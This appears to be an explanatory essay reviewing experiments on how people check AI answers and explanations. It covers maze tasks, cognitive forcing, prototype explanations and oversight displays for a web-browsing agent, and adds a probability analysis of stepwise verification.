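Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. A person has to decide whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit, and an AI system answers "yes". Given only that answer, the person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the system also draws its path, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Some well-known mathematical problems are also easier to check than to solve. Colouring a large map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match may take an enormous search, but anyone can check a finished map border by border. A drawn path can confirm that the maze has a solution, but a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove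 that there is none.

Whether highlighting part of a text helps a reader check a system's answer depends on the task. If a system answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted source, the reader can confirm it at once. If it classifies a film review as positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader has to do the original task and read the whole review to find out whether the reviewer also called the film terrible.

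Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier experiments, including Poursabzi-Sangdeh's apartment study. For each task, they recorded whether people with AI explanations did better than both unaided people and the AI alone. They judged that the explanation made the answer checkable in five tasks, and people with explanations did better in all five. They also did better in three of the other 24 tasks, but so did people who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence. This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks because Fok and Weld sorted the tasks themselves when the results were already public.

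Their argument does explain why a checkable answer is so valuable. Let a be the system's accuracy and h the person's. If checking is perfect, the person accepts every right answer and works out the rest alone, so

team accuracy = a + (1 − a) × h

In one example, a person who is right 80 per cent of the time works with a system that is right 10 per cent of the time, and together they are right 82 per cent of the time. If the system were right 80 per cent of the time, they would be right 96 per cent of the time, provided that the cases the system got wrong were no harder for the person than the others.

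### Varying the cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they gain from getting it right, so overreliance would be partly a choice. They tested this on mazes with 731 people recruited online, and measured overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accepted.

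Participants had to find which of four possible exits the path through a maze led to. The mazes were 10, 25 or 50 squares wide. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was usually right about 80 per cent of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion, and others also saw a highlighted path to the suggested exit. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. Another group got the path in words, such as "left, up, right". In one experiment, people earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer.

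In the table, a positive difference means more overreliance in the first condition than in the second. The differences are in the units of the researchers' statistical model, not percentage points.

| Comparison | Maze | Difference in overreliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No path, highlighted path | small | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| No path, highlighted path | medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
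| No path, highlighted path | large | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Path in words, highlighted path | medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Path in words, highlighted path | large | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| 1 cent, 50 cents | large | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

The highlighted path clearly helped only on the large mazes, where solving the maze alone was hardest. People who got the path in words accepted wrong answers about as often as people who got no explanation, although the words described the same route as the highlighted path. Money also made people more careful. In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

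These experiments are good evidence that the effort of checking affects people's decisions. They also gave explanations an unusual advantage, because every mistake was visible on the screen, for example as a line through a wall. When a network misjudges a borrower, its explanation may contain no visible sign of the error.

### Making people think first

A designer can make people think harder about the question instead of making explanations easier to check. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tried this with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think*. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested substitutes, estimating how much each would reduce the carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. In a quarter of the questions, it failed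 to recognise the main source of carbohydrates.

Some participants saw the advice immediately. Others had to choose for themselves first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to request the advice. The researchers call these obstacles cognitive forcing functions. The table shows how well participants picked the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
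| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The obstacles reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people who faced them still did much worse than people who had no AI. They also lost some of the benefit of good advice. The averages imply that when the AI was right, they were right about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for people who saw its advice immediately. Overall accuracy hardly changed. For a bank, the obstacles are worth using if wrongly accepting a recommendation costs more than wrongly rejecting one. Staff may not welcome them, however, because Buçinca's participants did best with the versions they liked and trusted least, as Vasconcelos and colleagues point out.

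### Resemblances that look convincing

In *HIVE*, Kim and colleagues tested four ways of explaining image classifiers on nearly 1,000 people. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree are prototype networks. ProtoPNet matches patches of a new picture with patches from training pictures, and ProtoTree arranges such comparisons as a decision tree. Grad-CAM produces a heat map, and BagNet bases its prediction on small patches of the image. The explanations led people to trust predictions even when the predictions were wrong, and people couldn't use the explanations to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

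It is hard to judge a ProtoPNet prediction from the matches it displays, because the network finds the closest match to each prototype in every picture. It therefore has pairs of patches to show whether or not the bird belongs to the predicted species. The user has to decide whether the patches are similar enough, and may be worse than the network at telling sparrows apart.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the design of *HIVE*'s test. *HIVE* asked people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, showed them prototypes sorted by class, and hid the network's similarity scores, so participants didn't see the comparison as the network makes it. The criticism of the ratings is fair, and the scores might have helped people notice when the network's choice was close. But when the network picks the wrong species, its scores favour that species, so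 showing them could also make the mistake more convincing.

### Answers with sources attached

Language models can write a fluent defence of almost any answer, which makes bad advice harder to resist. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites a 2024 fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues in which a model's explanations made people faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers. It also cites an exploratory 2025 experiment by Ma and colleagues with more encouraging results. People discussed graduate admissions decisions with a language model, and the discussion improved both their decisions and their judgement of when to rely on the model.

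Lee and colleagues, who built the food-science tool VArify, studied how five students checked answers against retrieved evidence. The students used a chat window beside two tables. One table listed the foods, chemicals and diseases the system had recognised in the question, and the other listed the facts it had retrieved. The researchers planted errors, such as reversing the meaning of positive and negative links between chemicals and diseases. Students tended to start from the system's answer and to trust evidence because it came in a neat table.

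Users could detect some errors only by noticing that something was missing from the table. For example, when someone asked why spinach is good for gout, the system recognised "gout" but not "spinach", so it never searched for spinach and the table had no row for it.

VArify shows the evidence before the answer. Six people with food-science experience used it to trace discrepancies back to the retrieved facts, and some recognised from their own knowledge that the database was incomplete. None could detect a missing fact they didn't already know. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether seeing the evidence first led to better decisions.

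### Reviewing an agent's work

An agent's trace contains far more to check than a cited answer does. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. Magentic-UI's standard display lists the planned steps, every action and a summary of each group of actions, alongside screenshots.

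In the first study, people used the agent on three tasks at the same time. One task was to work out how much a family with two small children would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price.

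Others noticed a problem but did not act on it. One participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway. Another believed the log entry that showed the agent adding three items to a pizza order, although the basket contained only two.

The second study compared three shorter displays of finished runs. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions. A cited summary linked each statement to a screenshot. A specification listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

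| Display | Correct verdicts, agent wrong | Correct verdicts, agent right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Cited summary | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The tasks differed between displays, so some of the gap may reflect task difficulty. Participants' comments suggest that the flowchart did badly because they judged answers by the agent's process, and an agent can follow a reasonable plan and still copy the wrong price. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the process seemed sensible, and one wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable".

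For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the specification. It marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, listed the assumptions, and linked every item to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants judged four results with this display and four with the standard one. Half of the results were wrong.

| | Standard display | New display |
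|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time, all verdicts | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time to reject a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong result (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People gave two more correct verdicts out of 48 with the new display than with the standard one. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with each display, so the whole gain came from two correct results that they had rejected with the standard display. The new display helped them find errors faster but didn't help them find more.

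The rise in misplaced confidence is the more worrying result, although its size is very uncertain with so few participants. The green ticks may have contributed to it, because the researchers wrote the annotations by hand from the agent's own account. If the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, that requirement still got a tick. A live system that generated its own checklist could repeat its mistakes in the same way.

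Participants could also open a browser and do the task themselves, which may have narrowed the difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't go to that much trouble in everyday use. The researchers conclude that the usual list of steps creates "an illusion of accountability".

### Is it safer to check one step at a time?

A bank could divide a long trace among several reviewers. Suppose that an argument has ten steps and that a different person checks each one. If every checker is right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all ten verdicts are right is

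0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If the bank rejects any argument with a flagged step, it rejects a sound argument 40 per cent of the time. If one step is faulty, the person who checks that step still catches the fault 95 per cent of the time. Splitting the work therefore mainly produces false alarms. The bank can reduce them by having a second person check each flagged step and rejecting the argument only if both object. A sound argument then passes 97.5 per cent of the time, but the two people together catch a faulty step only about 90 per cent of the time. The second opinion helps less if a badly written step confuses both people.

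Real judgements can be much less consistent than this. Zhang and colleagues summarise a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

Zhang and colleagues worked out mathematically when a series of small checks is safer than one large check. In their clearest example, a language model claims that multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers), A and B, gives C. To check this, a person picks a random column r of zeros and ones and compares A × (B × r) with C × r. This takes much less arithmetic than redoing the multiplication, and if C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time.

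People make mistakes in arithmetic, so let c be the chance that the person carries out a check correctly and q the greatest chance that a wrong answer passes a correct check. In the worst case, every botched check passes. A wrong answer then passes one check with a probability of at most

1 − c × (1 − q)

In the example, c is about 0.99 and q is 0.5, so the limit is about 50.4 per cent for one check and about 3.3 per cent for five in a row. A right answer must also pass all five checks, which requires an adequate response from the model each time. The researchers assume the model gives one 99 per cent of the time. They compare the five checks with one full multiplication that takes the same total effort. Their targets are to accept a wrong answer at most 5 per cent of the time and a right answer at least 90 per cent.

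| Method | Wrong answer accepted, at most | Right answer accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Only the five checks meet both targets. But the human error rates come from an assumed formula for mental load, not measurements. When the researchers halve the assumed load of the full multiplication, its figures become 3.4 and 96.6 per cent, and it also meets both targets.

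The random checks work well because each one tests the entire product, whereas checking step three of an argument normally gives no evidence about step seven. Zhang and colleagues' other example, a conference schedule, is more typical. If the schedule has to meet 20 requirements and breaks one of them, checking a requirement at random finds the conflict only one time in 20. The organiser would need 59 random checks to bring the chance of missing it below 5 per cent, so it would be better to check all 20 requirements once.

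### Can checking replace understanding?

Some researchers would check what deep networks produce instead of trying to explain the networks to users. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) proposes that qualified experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. People could then rely on the system because it performs consistently, whether or not they understand how it works. The proposal would replace post hoc explanations meant to win users' trust, but not inherently interpretable models or technical research on networks' internal workings.

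The experiments give this position some support, since explanations often raised people's trust without improving their judgement. Mathematics supports it more strongly, since the reader of a formally checked proof doesn't need to know how a model found the proof. Similarly, the officer who confirms a pay figure on a payslip doesn't need to know how the model found the figure.

Fok and Weld draw on older research by the psychologists Laughlin and Adamopoulos into when one member of a group can convince the others of a correct answer. The group needs a shared system, such as arithmetic, and enough information to settle the question. The members who couldn't find the answer must be able to recognise it, and the member who found it must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

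The question "Will this applicant default?" fails the requirement for enough information. Two applicants can have identical files, yet one may repay while the other defaults, so the officer cannot determine by inspection on the day of the decision which one will default. The bank can later compare predictions with outcomes over thousands of loans, but only for the applicants it approved, so this comparison cannot show which applicants it wrongly declined.

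A checker also depends on what the system shows. One participant in the agent studies said they could check particular facts but not whether the agent's search had been complete. The same problem arises with human advisers. In experiments by Michael and colleagues (2023), which Zhang and colleagues describe, judges questioned a single adviser who argued for one answer, and many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

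People can rely on a claim without understanding how a model produced it if they can test the claim itself with reasonable effort. For predictions about people, a record of accuracy is weaker evidence than such a test, even when the outcomes are known. The pneumonia model that gave asthmatic patients a low risk of death would have passed a test against hospital records. A doctor could see the danger of using it to allocate care by reading what it had learned about asthma, but not by counting its correct predictions.
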